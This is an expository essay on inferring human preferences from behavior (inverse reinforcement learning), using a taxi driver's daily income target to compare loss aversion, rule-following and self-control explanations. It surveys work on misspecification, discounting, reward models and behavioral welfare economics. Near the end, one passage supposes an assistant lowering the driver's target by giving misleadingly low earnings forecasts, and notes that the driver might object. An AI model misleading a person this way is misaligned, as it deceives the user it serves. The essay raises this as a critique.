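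For such languages, they prove that the degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest compatible pair, and that reversing both the planner and the rewards changes the complexity by at most c. But being close to the simplest may not be enough, because the usual way to turn simplicity into probability halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit of program length. An explanation only 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely.

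The argument against simplicity therefore also needs the claim that the explanation people would consider reasonable is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture. An earlier version of their paper assumed a precise form of it in a theorem. NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published the referees' reports on that version. One referee called the assumption strong and unjustified, and warned that if the constants were large, the degenerate pairs would be among an enormous number of similarly simple ones. The referee found the explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

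Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons for the conjecture. First, human biases are intricate. In the anchoring effect, for example, an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to state by how much. Second, ideas of what is rational differ between cultures, and even one person's ideas change over time. Third, nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behavior, despite a long search.

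The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the policy already includes every effect that biases have on behavior. A reasonable explanation can therefore be very complex without being more complex than the policy. The shortest program for a person's behavior might represent what the person wants and plan how to get it. The degenerate pairs would then have to include that whole program plus a few extra lines, and the reasonable explanation would be the simplest.

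The disagreement about rationality is better evidence for the conjecture. A reasonable explanation has to classify the driver's target as a preference or an error, and the policy doesn't include that classification. If the observer has to add it, the explanation gets longer. But this shows only that the conjecture is plausible, because the shortest program that produces the behavior might already include the classification.

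Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity alone doesn't reliably distinguish the loss-averse driver from one who hates money and minimizes their own reward. This problem is narrower, and one more assumption would solve it.

### Whether weak assumptions are enough

Another referee doubted that the result mattered much in practice, writing that IRL researchers already knew rewards were ambiguous and that their methods still performed well enough. This is a fair reply when the goal is to imitate a skilled person, as in much of robotics, since any reward function that reproduces the behavior will do. It doesn't apply to an assistant that is supposed to correct the driver's mistakes, because reproducing the behavior would reproduce the mistakes.

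A few assumptions that nearly everyone shares would exclude the strangest explanations of behavior. If people tend to get what they want more often than chance would predict, we can rule out explanations that reverse their rewards. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) assumes for this reason that the planner is close to optimal. If people care about money and rest, and not about conforming to whatever they happen to do, we can also rule out the other degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann accept much of this. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences, so they must share assumptions of this kind, but Armstrong and Mindermann aim to show that those assumptions can't come from observed behavior alone.

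*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes instead to collect behavior on tasks where the researcher already knows the rewards, and to learn from it how behavior relates to rewards. This might work well for a game with a score. For taxi drivers, the researcher would first have to assume that drivers doing such a task wanted only the money, but a driver who hates falling short of a target in the cab may hate it in that task too. If the researcher treated that dislike as an error, the trained system would also treat it as an error in every other task.

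The two explanations at the top of the table are consistent with all the weak assumptions. The rule-follower and the loss-averse driver both want money and rest, and both are much better at getting them than someone who stops at random.

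## Fitting a model of the person's errors

The rule-follower and the loss-averse driver need different kinds of help, so an observer who wants to help them has to model people's errors as well as their preferences. Such a model depends on what the state includes, a choice that is easy to overlook, because nothing outside the state can affect the modeled driver's rewards or decisions.

### What the state includes

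Suppose half of all days pay $15 an hour and half pay $20, and the driver always stops at $150. An observer records only how many hours the driver has worked. After 7.5 hours, the driver goes home on every $20 day and keeps going on every $15 day, so the observer sees the driver stop half the time. In a softmax model, an even split means indifference, but the loss-averse driver is not indifferent on either kind of day. With the effort costs from the opening example, another hour is worth $8 more than its effort on a $15 day and $2 less on a $20 day. The observer has mistaken a strict target for noise, which is the effect of missing information that Rawat and Rust describe.

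If the state includes the driver's income, the observer can fit the same behavior exactly. But an observer who models the driver as noisily rational will then infer that the income target is part of the reward, even if the driver is just following a rule.

An observer can also include income in the state and restrict how the reward depends on it, as Buchholz and colleagues did by counting every dollar equally. If the drivers actually had income targets, the fitted model could explain the targets' effect only through the value drivers place on their time or through chance.

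Armstrong and Mindermann note that a state can contain a person's whole history, so in principle it can represent any pattern in behavior. In practice, observers have to choose what the state includes. If a driver's target depends on expectations, the state must include what the driver expected that morning, which trip records don't contain. A state that resets each morning cannot represent a driver who aims for $300 over two days.

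### Predictions for a $30 day

Choosing the wrong planner can be costly when pay changes. Suppose the observer includes income and fits a one-day version of the standard model to the $15 Monday and the $20 Tuesday. In this version, the driver weighs each day's income against that day's effort, and every extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. Let the value of another dollar be proportional to y^(−γ), where y is the day's income, and the cost of another hour to h^φ, where h is hours. The driver stops when the two balance, which gives a wage elasticity of

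(1 − γ) ÷ (γ + φ)

The elasticity across the two days is −1, which the formula approaches only when γ is very large. With φ at 1, a γ of 3 gives −0.5 and a γ of 99 gives −0.98. When γ is 99, a dollar earned at $151.50 is worth little more than a third of a dollar earned at $150. The fitted model represents the target as a very steep fall in the value of money as earnings rise. It predicts a shift of about 5 hours on a day that pays $30 an hour.

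A driver with a bend at $150 and a λ of 2 would also reach the target after 5 hours, but would still value each dollar above it at a full dollar. Another hour brings in $30 and takes effort equivalent to losing $16, so the driver continues until an hour's effort is equivalent to losing $30, after about 10.8 hours.

If the target is what the driver expects to earn, it moves with an announced rate, so the driver maximizes consumption utility. (Monday's and Tuesday's rates must then both have surprised a driver who had expected to make $150.)

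| Model fitted to the two days | Hours on an announced $15 day | Hours on an announced $30 day |
|---|---|---|
| One-day standard model | 10 | 5 |
| Rule of stopping at $150 | 10 | 5 |
| Loss aversion around a fixed $150 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Loss aversion around expected income | 4.6 | 10.8 |

The 4.6-hour figure relies on Kőszegi and Rabin's assumption that people hold the best of the expectations that would come true. An expectation of $150 on a $15 day would also come true, because the driver would dislike falling short enough to keep working until he earned it. The prediction of 10.8 hours for the $30 day is safer, since a driver who planned to work less would not keep to that plan. A driver surprised by the $30 rate would work just as long, because the raise is large enough to outweigh the effect of the target.

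An assistant that trusted the one-day standard model would book the driver for five hours on the $30 day. If the driver were loss-averse, they would lose $175 of income to save effort worth about $134.

### How wrong a planner can be

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the planner an observer can afford. Suppose the person's true planner g turns the true reward R* into behavior, while the observer assumes a planner f. With unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward R′ for which

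f(R′) = g(R*)

Skalse and Abate ask when R′ is close enough to R*. A weak standard requires the two rewards to have the same best policies. A stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. An assistant needs the stricter standard when it has to choose between two imperfect schedules.

An observer who assumes that people always act optimally can tolerate no errors, even by the weak standard. The noisily rational model gets the best policies right as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The errors don't have to follow the softmax formula. But the model gets the whole ranking right only if the observer's sole mistake is about σ, the overall amount of noise. For example, an observer who assumes a σ of $10 when it is $15 will shrink every difference in value by a third, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

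Suppose a driver chooses the better action 90 percent of the time, regardless of the stakes. Going on is worth $1 more than quitting in one situation and $20 more in another. The softmax model infers a difference in value of 2.2σ in both. It correctly ranks going on above quitting each time, but an assistant that could correct only one of the two decisions would not know which mattered more.

The rule-follower fails even the weak standard, because this driver's most likely action on Tuesday at $150 is to stop, although exchanging the shifts would be better.

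Skalse and Abate also show that none of the common planners guarantees the correct optimal policies if the observer uses the wrong discount factor or is wrong about the effects of actions. They find the result about discounting surprising, since researchers often pick a discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. But the theorem requires exactly the same optimal policies, and they expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), however, they conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

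Restricting the possible rewards can help. If a person cares about only one event, such as reaching a destination, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. Economists who assume that drivers care only about income and hours also rule out many of the alternatives that these theorems allow, but they may rule out the true one too.

### People whose plans change

Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor for each step of delay. Many psychologists think people discount hyperbolically instead, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Hyperbolic discounters can change their minds as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* gives the example of someone considering a gym membership. Joining costs 1, exercising at the next step costs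 16, and the benefit one step later is 30. With k = 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

There are three ways to plan with such preferences:

- A resolute person joins and exercises as planned.
- A naive person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home.
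- A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join.

All three have the same reward function and the same discounting. The driver who uses a $150 target to keep from quitting early resembles the sophisticated person, except that the driver has found a way to keep to the plan.

One theorem in the paper shows that nearly every environment has reward functions that produce the same behavior under one way of discounting but different behavior under another. An observer who knows exactly how a person discounts and what kind of planner they are may therefore still be unable to work out what a consistent planner would do for them. The theorem excludes cases where the two ways of discounting give the next step the same weight relative to the present, but a related theorem constructs environments where the problem arises even then. So an assistant that wants to act on the driver's interests without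 the driver's impatience may not be able to learn how from behavior alone. Neither theorem deals with targets, and the paper leaves loss aversion to future work.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in a model of a person by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behavior, which is zero when the two match. For example, if a driver stops half the time in a situation where the model predicts 10 percent, the divergence is 0.51.

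When actions vary continuously, like the force on a steering wheel, a model can be as close as you like to the person's behavior in every situation and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. The proof constructs such a case by changing the person's action probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. Real biases are unlikely to work this way, so the result is weak evidence about what happens in practice.

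Their positive result requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward's parameters, which roughly means that it curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average divergence. Halving the typical error may therefore require cutting the divergence to a quarter.

An income target can violate this condition. If a loss-averse driver's target is far above anything the driver earns, moving it from $300 to $350 changes no decision. The log-probabilities are then flat, so the result gives no bound on the error. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the reward if the model were right, so they don't address the problem of telling the rule-follower from the loss-averse driver.

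For shortsightedness, they bound the divergence in terms of the error in the discount factor. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 200, too high to guarantee anything useful. Their simulations are more encouraging, since the error in the reward grew steadily with the divergence, without jumps.

They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways, so a model that assumed skilled play got the location wrong. The error shrank as the researchers blended the players' real behavior into the model. However, each step of the blend brought the model closer to how the players really behaved, and a researcher improving a model of taxi drivers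 wouldn't know which changes would do that. The reward was also a single number that the players had no reason to disagree about.

These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's. Large errors are possible when the reward can take any form, but less likely when it has a few parameters that all affect behavior smoothly.

### Errors that reveal preferences

An observer can sometimes learn more from a person who makes errors than from a flawless planner. If a driver always takes the better action, going home after eight hours shows only that another hour was worth less than its effort. If a noisy driver goes home 60 percent of the time, the observer can also estimate roughly how much less, but only by knowing how noisy the driver's choices are.

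In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and measured how well an observer who knew the bias could infer their rewards. They used small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. Every type of bias except loss aversion had some setting that made the reward easier to infer than rational behavior did. Optimism helped most, followed by misjudging one's control over events.

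In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, an observer learned almost nothing from a driver who planned seven steps ahead, because that driver merged the same way under all four. A driver who planned three steps ahead drove worse, and sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much the driver valued speed. Watching this driver gave the observer 0.70 units of information, about as much as narrowing four possibilities to two.

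*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a related effect for people making yes-or-no decisions with incomplete information. The less certain the right answer, the easier it is to infer how a person weighs one kind of mistake against the other, even if their decisions aren't optimal.

These benefits depend on knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues found that wrongly modeling a biased person as noisily rational could lead to worse conclusions about their preferences than ignoring the behavior and keeping the initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better than the noisily rational model.

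Their treatment of loss aversion shows why it is harder to classify than shortsightedness. They apply a function f to each reward r before the person plans, with f(r) = log(1 + r) for gains and −c log(1 + |r|) for losses, where c is the extra weight on losses. They point out that this is the same as planning rationally for the reward f(r). The researcher decides whether the person really wants r or f(r), and the simulated behavior is the same either way. They also measure losses from zero at each step. Every fare is a gain by that measure, so their version of loss aversion would not produce a daily target.

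### Choosing from a list of biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers a person's errors and preferences together. The model covers every combination of what the person likes, what they believe, how noisily they choose, how strongly they discount the future, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or consistent over time. It starts by treating all values in a fixed range as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to update those probabilities from the person's actions.

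In one test, the observer watches someone choose where to eat three times. Twice, the person passes close to a doughnut shop and ends up there. The third time, the person takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches a vegetarian cafe. The observer assigns a 59 percent probability to the explanation that the person prefers the cafe but sometimes gives in to temptation. A model that doesn't allow for changes of plan infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the long route as noise.

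Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people what the person preferred, and 54 percent said the cafe. This only weakly supports the model, because with a margin of error of 7 points, the true split could be even. In another test, people explained the same kinds of routes in their own words and often mentioned temptation or false beliefs, which is better evidence that people explain behavior by the kinds of errors on the list.

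The observer can infer the reward only because of the list and the starting probabilities. Without them, any preference could fit the behavior, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. Neither targets nor loss aversion is on the list, but an observer could add both. The two days in the taxi would not change the probability of targets relative to loss aversion, since both predict those days equally well.

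Observing a day that pays $30 an hour could help. If the driver worked past five hours, the strict rule would be wrong. If the driver stopped at $150 after five hours, loss aversion would still be possible. The driver would then have to value avoiding another hour's effort at $30 or more after five hours, and at least as much after ten, so λ would have to be at least 2 to explain Monday. The answer would therefore depend partly on the observer's starting probabilities for effort and λ.

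### Learning the planner from data

An observer who doesn't want to rely on a list of biases can try to learn the planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* did this with a neural network that takes an environment and a reward and produces a policy. The paper's simulated people moved around small grids with walls and a few rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some were optimal, some were shortsighted, overconfident, or underconfident, and some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each type came with and without noise.

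The method assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. It also assumes either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some environments or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, the researchers first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner. They judged each inferred reward by how much true reward an optimal planner would earn by following it.

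| Planner | Share of the maximum reward, average over 12 kinds of people |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned together with rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned together with rewards, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner beat both standard assumptions on average, but the network did not plan very accurately. When the person was optimal, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1 percent and the learned planners about 87 percent. But the exact algorithm earned only 8.7 percent when it modeled a noisy person as optimal.

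The version in the last row of the table, trained without the optimal start, learned a nearly worthless reward. Yet it predicted an optimal person's moves on new grids better than any other version, with 72 percent accuracy compared with 60 to 64 percent for the versions above it. It also earned the same 2.6 percent for all 12 kinds of people, as we would expect if the learned planner ignored the rewards. Such a planner is one of the degenerate explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and here it seems to have arisen in ordinary training.

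The researchers didn't test targets or loss aversion. Starting from an optimal planner would favor the loss-aversion explanation, because a loss-averse driver optimizes and a rule-follower doesn't. The method would then record the target as a preference because of its starting point rather than the driver's behavior.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

Another approach is to learn only how far ahead a person plans. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fit several planners that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. A separate model then estimates which planner the person is using in each situation.

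They tested the method on recordings of 52 people in a simulated street-crossing task and 47 in a highway-driving game. On episodes they had held back, it predicted people's actions correctly 64.7 percent of the time in the crossing task and 71.8 percent in the highway game, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 percent for a standard method. The estimated depth of planning also correlated with people's reports of anxiety and impulsiveness.

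This is good evidence that varying foresight helps predict behavior. It is less clear that the method is better at finding out what people want, since the reward it inferred was consistent with the standard method's. To narrow down the reward, the researchers made two assumptions that don't come from the data: that one reward applies at every depth, and that it contains none of the shaping terms that would otherwise leave it ambiguous.

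Limited foresight could also explain the taxi driver's income target. In the earlier example, where the next hour loses $3 but may lead to a very good one, a driver who looks two hours ahead keeps working, while one who looks only one hour ahead quits. If the state includes income, the method could fit a driver who stops at $150 by estimating that the driver's foresight shrinks at that point. That fit would not show whether the real cause was a rule or loss aversion.

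### Limiting the size of the errors

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a limit on the size of each person's errors instead of a description of them. For each person observed, someone declares how far that person's behavior might fall short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function under which each person's shortfall is within the limit declared for them.

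Observing more people can only shrink the set of surviving rewards. If a mixture of the observed people comes close to optimal behavior and the limits are tight, the optimal policy is nearly best under every surviving reward. A second theorem gives a similar guarantee when nobody is close to optimal, if the observed people differ enough to rule out every badly wrong reward. Both theorems assume that the declared limits are correct and that everyone shares the same reward, which seems doubtful for taxi drivers.

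Whether the income target can be explained as a mistake depends on how large an error the observer allows. If the driver cares only about income and effort, with the effort costs from the opening example, the best shifts would have been 4.6 and 6.7 hours, and the actual shifts were worth about $36 less to the driver. If the driver is loss-averse, the actual shifts were the best ones. An observer who allows errors of up to $40 keeps both explanations, but one who allows only $10 is left with loss aversion, having assumed in advance that the driver doesn't make mistakes as large as the first explanation requires.

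### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models often infer rewards from people's choices between two answers instead of from their behavior over time. The usual formula, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. This is the softmax rule for two options, so it makes the same assumption that people's errors are random and become rarer as more is at stake. If people usually choose A only because it is longer and they are too rushed to read either answer closely, the model still gives A a higher reward, and more comparisons of the same kind don't correct this. Differences between raters cause trouble too. For the same pair of answers, a careful rater who nearly always chooses A implies a larger difference in reward than a careless one who often picks B. Kim, Deshmukh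 and colleagues prove that a method that applies this formula to ranked demonstrations can keep a fixed error in the reward, even with data for which the error bound of their own method is as small as one likes.

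## Deciding whether a fitted reference point is a preference or a mistake

Suppose the observer knows that the driver has an income target of $150 and that a dollar below it counts twice as much as a dollar above it. The other question Kőszegi and Rabin noted, whether targeting is irrational, is still open. The assistant still has to decide whether to exchange Monday's and Tuesday's shifts for an extra $12.50.

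### Error, preference or useful device

The main argument that targeting is an error is that it costs drivers income, 5 to 10 percent in the simulation by Camerer's group. The new drivers in Farber's data also responded more strongly to pay as they gained experience, which suggests a mistake because people tend to make fewer mistakes as they learn.

But forgone income is a loss only to someone who would rather have had the money. A driver who hates to fall short of a target may be giving up $12.50 to avoid a bad Monday, much as people pay for insurance. The evidence on experience is ambiguous too. Drivers who learn where to find passengers may respond more to pay without changing their attitude to targets, and a driver who has had many bad Mondays may mind them less. Thakral and Tô also found that experienced drivers reacted at least as strongly to recent income as others did.

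Those who see targeting as a preference argue that falling short is unpleasant in itself, so avoiding it is as reasonable as avoiding tiredness. Kőszegi and Rabin count gains and losses as part of a person's true well-being in their model, although they doubt this is entirely right. They suggest that people give losses too much weight because they consider each decision separately and underestimate how soon they will get used to a loss.

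The driver could therefore be partly right. Suppose a dollar is always worth a dollar in itself, and the driver acts as if each dollar of shortfall also brings disappointment as bad as losing another dollar. The exchange would leave the driver $37.50 short on Monday. If the disappointment fades by evening and is only as bad as losing 30 cents per dollar of shortfall, it amounts to $11.25, and the extra $12.50 is worth having. If it is as bad as losing 35 cents per dollar, it amounts to about $13.13, and the driver is right to refuse. Stopping times reflect the disappointment the driver expects, so we can't use them to determine which figure is correct.

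Even people who correctly predict how strongly they will feel losses may not act in their own best interests. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, shoes worth $100 to a shopper are equally likely to cost nothing or $50. The shopper can't credibly plan to turn down free shoes, so they come to expect the shoes and will then pay $50 for them too. Paying $50 feels like a loss compared with getting them free. If that loss weighs heavily enough, the shopper would have been better off if the shoes had never been for sale. With η at 1, this requires a λ above 7, which is very high, but the example still shows that an assistant can't assume a loss-averse person's choices are best for them.

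The third interpretation is that the target helps the driver, either with self-control or by saving thinking. If it only saves thinking, a fixed number of hours would be just as easy to follow and would earn the driver more. This objection is weaker for drivers who need a certain sum by evening, as many of the Kenyan drivers did.

If the target is for self-control, the question becomes which of the driver's conflicting preferences is the mistake. In the morning, the driver wants to work until they have earned $150, but after five hours in traffic they want to go home. An assistant that helps them keep to the target favors the morning preference. Most people would probably agree with that choice, but by the afternoon the driver may know something they didn't know in the morning, such as how tiring the day would be.

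### Splitting the estimated weight in two

The model that Crawford and Meng fitted puts a weight of η on gain-loss utility and 1 − η on consumption utility. Stopping times can show that 1 − η + ηλ is 2, but not what η and λ are separately. This is another gap in the data, and it matters even to an assistant that has settled on an interpretation.

The table below shows three pairs that give a value of 2. The fifth column is for a driver more than $20 short of the target.

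| η | λ | One more dollar below the target | One more dollar above the target | Lowering the target by $20 | One more dollar if gain-loss utility doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 0 |

All three drivers stop at the same time on every shift, but a lower target would benefit them by different amounts. Lowering it by $20 removes $20 of loss, which is worth 20ηλ units. Since a dollar is worth two units to a driver who is short of the target, these drivers would pay up to $15, $12.50 and $20. If drivers could buy lower targets, we could infer η from the most they would pay, but trip records contain no such choice.

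The last column shows what remains if an assistant discards gain-loss utility as a bias. The first two drivers still want income and rest, in the same proportions. The third cared only about gains and losses, so no preferences remain, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer a normal shift to fifteen hours of unpaid driving. Kőszegi and Rabin avoid this case by fixing the weight on consumption utility at 1, a modeling choice that the driver's behavior doesn't support over the alternative.

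Whether the assistant should exchange the shifts can also depend on the split. If gain-loss utility counts, the exchange leaves each driver 25 units worse off. If it doesn't, the exchange leaves the first driver 6.25 units better off and the second 9.4, and makes no difference to the third. Suppose the assistant gives a 25 percent chance to the view that gain-loss utility counts. The expected value of the exchange is then −1.6 units for the first driver, +0.8 for the second and −6.25 for the third. The assistant should exchange only the second driver's shifts, but it can't tell from the drivers' records which driver it is dealing with.

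### Proposals from behavioral welfare economics

Economists have proposed several ways to judge what is good for people whose choices depend on things like reference points. Each requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, but the proposals introduce it at different points.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 relying on the choices a person makes consistently. They consider one option better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, however the choice is framed. A frame is a feature of the situation that affects the choice but, in the analyst's judgment, doesn't affect how good the options are.

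For example, an app could show the driver either a daily total or a two-day total. The loss-averse driver would refuse the exchange with the daily display but accept it with the two-day display and a $300 target, so the proposal doesn't rank the two schedules. Under the proposal, an offer of $10 more on each day for the same hours would count as an improvement, because the driver would accept it with either display.

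This approach is cautious and often gives no answer in exactly the cases where people disagree. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst exclude choices that a person makes under a misunderstanding, which can produce an answer. But an analyst who considers daily totals misleading will conclude that the driver should exchange the shifts, while one who considers two-day totals misleading will conclude the opposite.

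Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn about the preferences of people who choose the same way in every frame. Suppose an experimenter assigns the two displays to drivers at random, and 20 percent accept the exchange with the daily display and 70 percent with the two-day display. If every driver who accepts with the daily display would also accept with the two-day display, then 20 percent of drivers accept with either display, 30 percent refuse with either, and 50 percent accept only with the two-day display. Of the half who choose consistently, 40 percent want the exchange.

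To infer what the other half want, an analyst has to know how drivers' preferences relate to their sensitivity to the display. If both halves have the same preferences, 40 percent of all drivers want the exchange. Without that assumption, the share could be from 20 to 70 percent. Equal preferences are doubtful here, because the loss-averse driver changes their answer with the display and so belongs to the inconsistent half. The method also assumes that the display has no effect on well-being, which is wrong if seeing a daily shortfall spoils the driver's evening.

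Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, deal with reference points directly. They write a person's welfare as

U* = u(x) + y + πv(x, r)

where x is the good that has a reference point r, y is spending on everything else, and v is the gain-loss utility. The analyst sets π to 1 if gain-loss utility is a real preference and to 0 if it is a bias. The normative assumption is thus a number that anyone can see and change.

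Their most useful result is that some policies are good for people whichever value is right. In a simple model of loss aversion, lowering the reference point helps people or at least does no harm, because they suffer smaller losses if the losses are real and do less to avoid them if the losses are a bias.

With the effort costs from the opening example, lowering Monday's target from $150 to $135 would shorten the driver's shift from ten hours to nine. The driver would give up $15 of income and avoid effort that costs about $27, for a net gain of about $12. Neither shift ends below its target, so the gain is the same for both values of π. The assistant may therefore be able to help with the target even when it can't decide whether to exchange the shifts.

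Reck and Seibold apply their method to German pensions. Many Germans retire exactly at the official retirement age, and financial incentives don't explain why. Reck and Seibold infer that people treat this age as a reference point for leisure, and that retiring later feels like a loss. They estimate that raising the official age by a year would improve welfare whether people's attachment to it is a bias or a preference. Paying people much more to retire later, however, is justified if the attachment is a bias but could do harm if it is a preference.

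Taken literally, the simple model implies that the retirement age should be as high as possible and the income target as low as possible. Reck and Seibold recognize this problem, and in the published version (2026) they claim benefits only for local increases in the retirement age. The sign of the welfare effect can also change if people have a second reference point, as Crawford and Meng's drivers do for hours. A driver who uses the target for self-control could go home too early if the target were lower. And if the target depends on the driver's expectations, an assistant could lower it by giving misleadingly low earnings forecasts. This would be an improvement under the formula, though the driver might reasonably object to being misled.

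### Letting people reconsider their choices

Another option is to ask people whether they made a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, call a choice a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by it after understanding both the rule and the choice. They tested this on 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, in three stages:

1. Participants saw six standard rules of rational choice. One was transitivity, which says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay.
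2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had selected because people often break the rules on them.
3. They saw each case where they had broken a rule they had endorsed. They could change the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

About 85 percent of participants endorsed each rule, but those who endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47 percent of the time, dropped the rule 13 percent of the time, and left the conflict in place 37 percent of the time.

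People may have endorsed the rules just to please the experimenters, so Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the transitivity example. Only about 10 percent endorsed these, so blind agreement is an unlikely explanation. People may also have revised their choices to look consistent, which is harder to rule out. In a shorter online version, people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit the rule than to drop the rule. They may have had more real mistakes to correct or been more willing to defer to a rule that sounded official.

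A later replication makes the results look less general. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on one of the rules, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this rule, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found that people regard violations as mistakes only for this rule and transitivity.

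One of the rules for which they found no such evidence says to choose a lottery that gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount. Breaking that rule is hard to defend as a matter of taste, and 90 percent of the original participants had endorsed it. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of more complicated rules, even when someone points them out. If so, sticking to a choice does not necessarily show that it is a preference.

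We could run a similar test with drivers. We would first ask a driver to endorse the rule "if two schedules take the same hours, I want the one that pays more", and then show them that the exchanged shifts would have paid $312.50 instead of $300. If the driver then changed the schedule, that would suggest they regard the target as a mistake, but if they dropped the rule because Monday would end $37.50 short, that would suggest the target is a preference.

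However, the choice of rule could bias the result. This rule compares totals over both days, so a driver who endorses it has already agreed to look beyond a single day. The same driver might also endorse "I don't want to finish a day below my target", and a test based on that rule would count the exchange as the mistake. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes such tests as involving some "education" or "preaching", and a researcher who explains only one of these rules is doing some of both.

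A driver's answer can also depend on when the researcher asks. A driver who considers the schedule calmly on Sunday may not remember how bad it feels to go home short of the target, while one who considers it on Monday night may exaggerate how long the feeling will last. Whichever answer the researcher uses, they are making a normative assumption about which moment should count.

### Asking what the target is for

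The observer could also ask drivers for their targets. This would help because a hidden target can fit any behavior, and Blow and Crawford report that Crawford and colleagues elicited reference points directly in 2025. But people may not intend to stop at the target they state. Few of the Stockholm street-paper sellers with targets said they would stop if they reached theirs early, so an assistant that sent the others home at their targets would have misunderstood them. Asking can also change the answer, since a driver who has to name a sum every morning may start to care about it.

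It may be more informative to ask what the target is for, or to make offers that only some drivers should accept. Consider two:

- a binding schedule of 7.5 hours on Monday and 10 on Tuesday
- a suggested schedule of 8.75 hours on both days, which the driver can abandon at any time

| Why the driver stops at $150 | Binding exchange | Suggested equal shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Feels a shortfall as a loss | Declines | Declines |
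| Finds the rule easy to follow | Accepts | Accepts |
| Uses the target to keep from quitting early | Accepts | Declines |

The loss-averse driver declines both offers because Monday would end below target under either one. The driver with a self-control problem wants the binding schedule but expects to abandon the nonbinding one after a few hours. Telling all three drivers apart would be harder with trip records alone.

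The assistant would still misclassify some drivers from their responses to the offers. A driver who dislikes commitments might turn down the binding exchange for that reason alone, and one who doesn't foresee quitting early might accept the equal shifts and then go home after five hours. More seriously, a driver who overestimates how much a shortfall will hurt would decline both offers, just like one who estimates it correctly. The assistant can therefore use the offers to learn why a driver has a target, but not whether the driver is right about how a shortfall will feel.

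Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest using their method to find out whether people want to follow a given rule of thumb. A driver could choose between having an app end every shift at $150 and deciding each day when to stop. Choosing the app would show that the driver wants the rule, which is evidence against treating it as a mistake. But the driver might want it for any of the three reasons in the table, and might never have considered working a fixed number of hours instead.

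### Intervening to reveal a bias

An observer can change what happens to a person and watch the response, instead of asking. Biechy and colleagues work out when this can reveal a bias that passive observation can't. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail at unknown rates, and learns from the results. The observer sees only the choices. A biased person sometimes sees a failure as a success or the reverse, but otherwise learns correctly.

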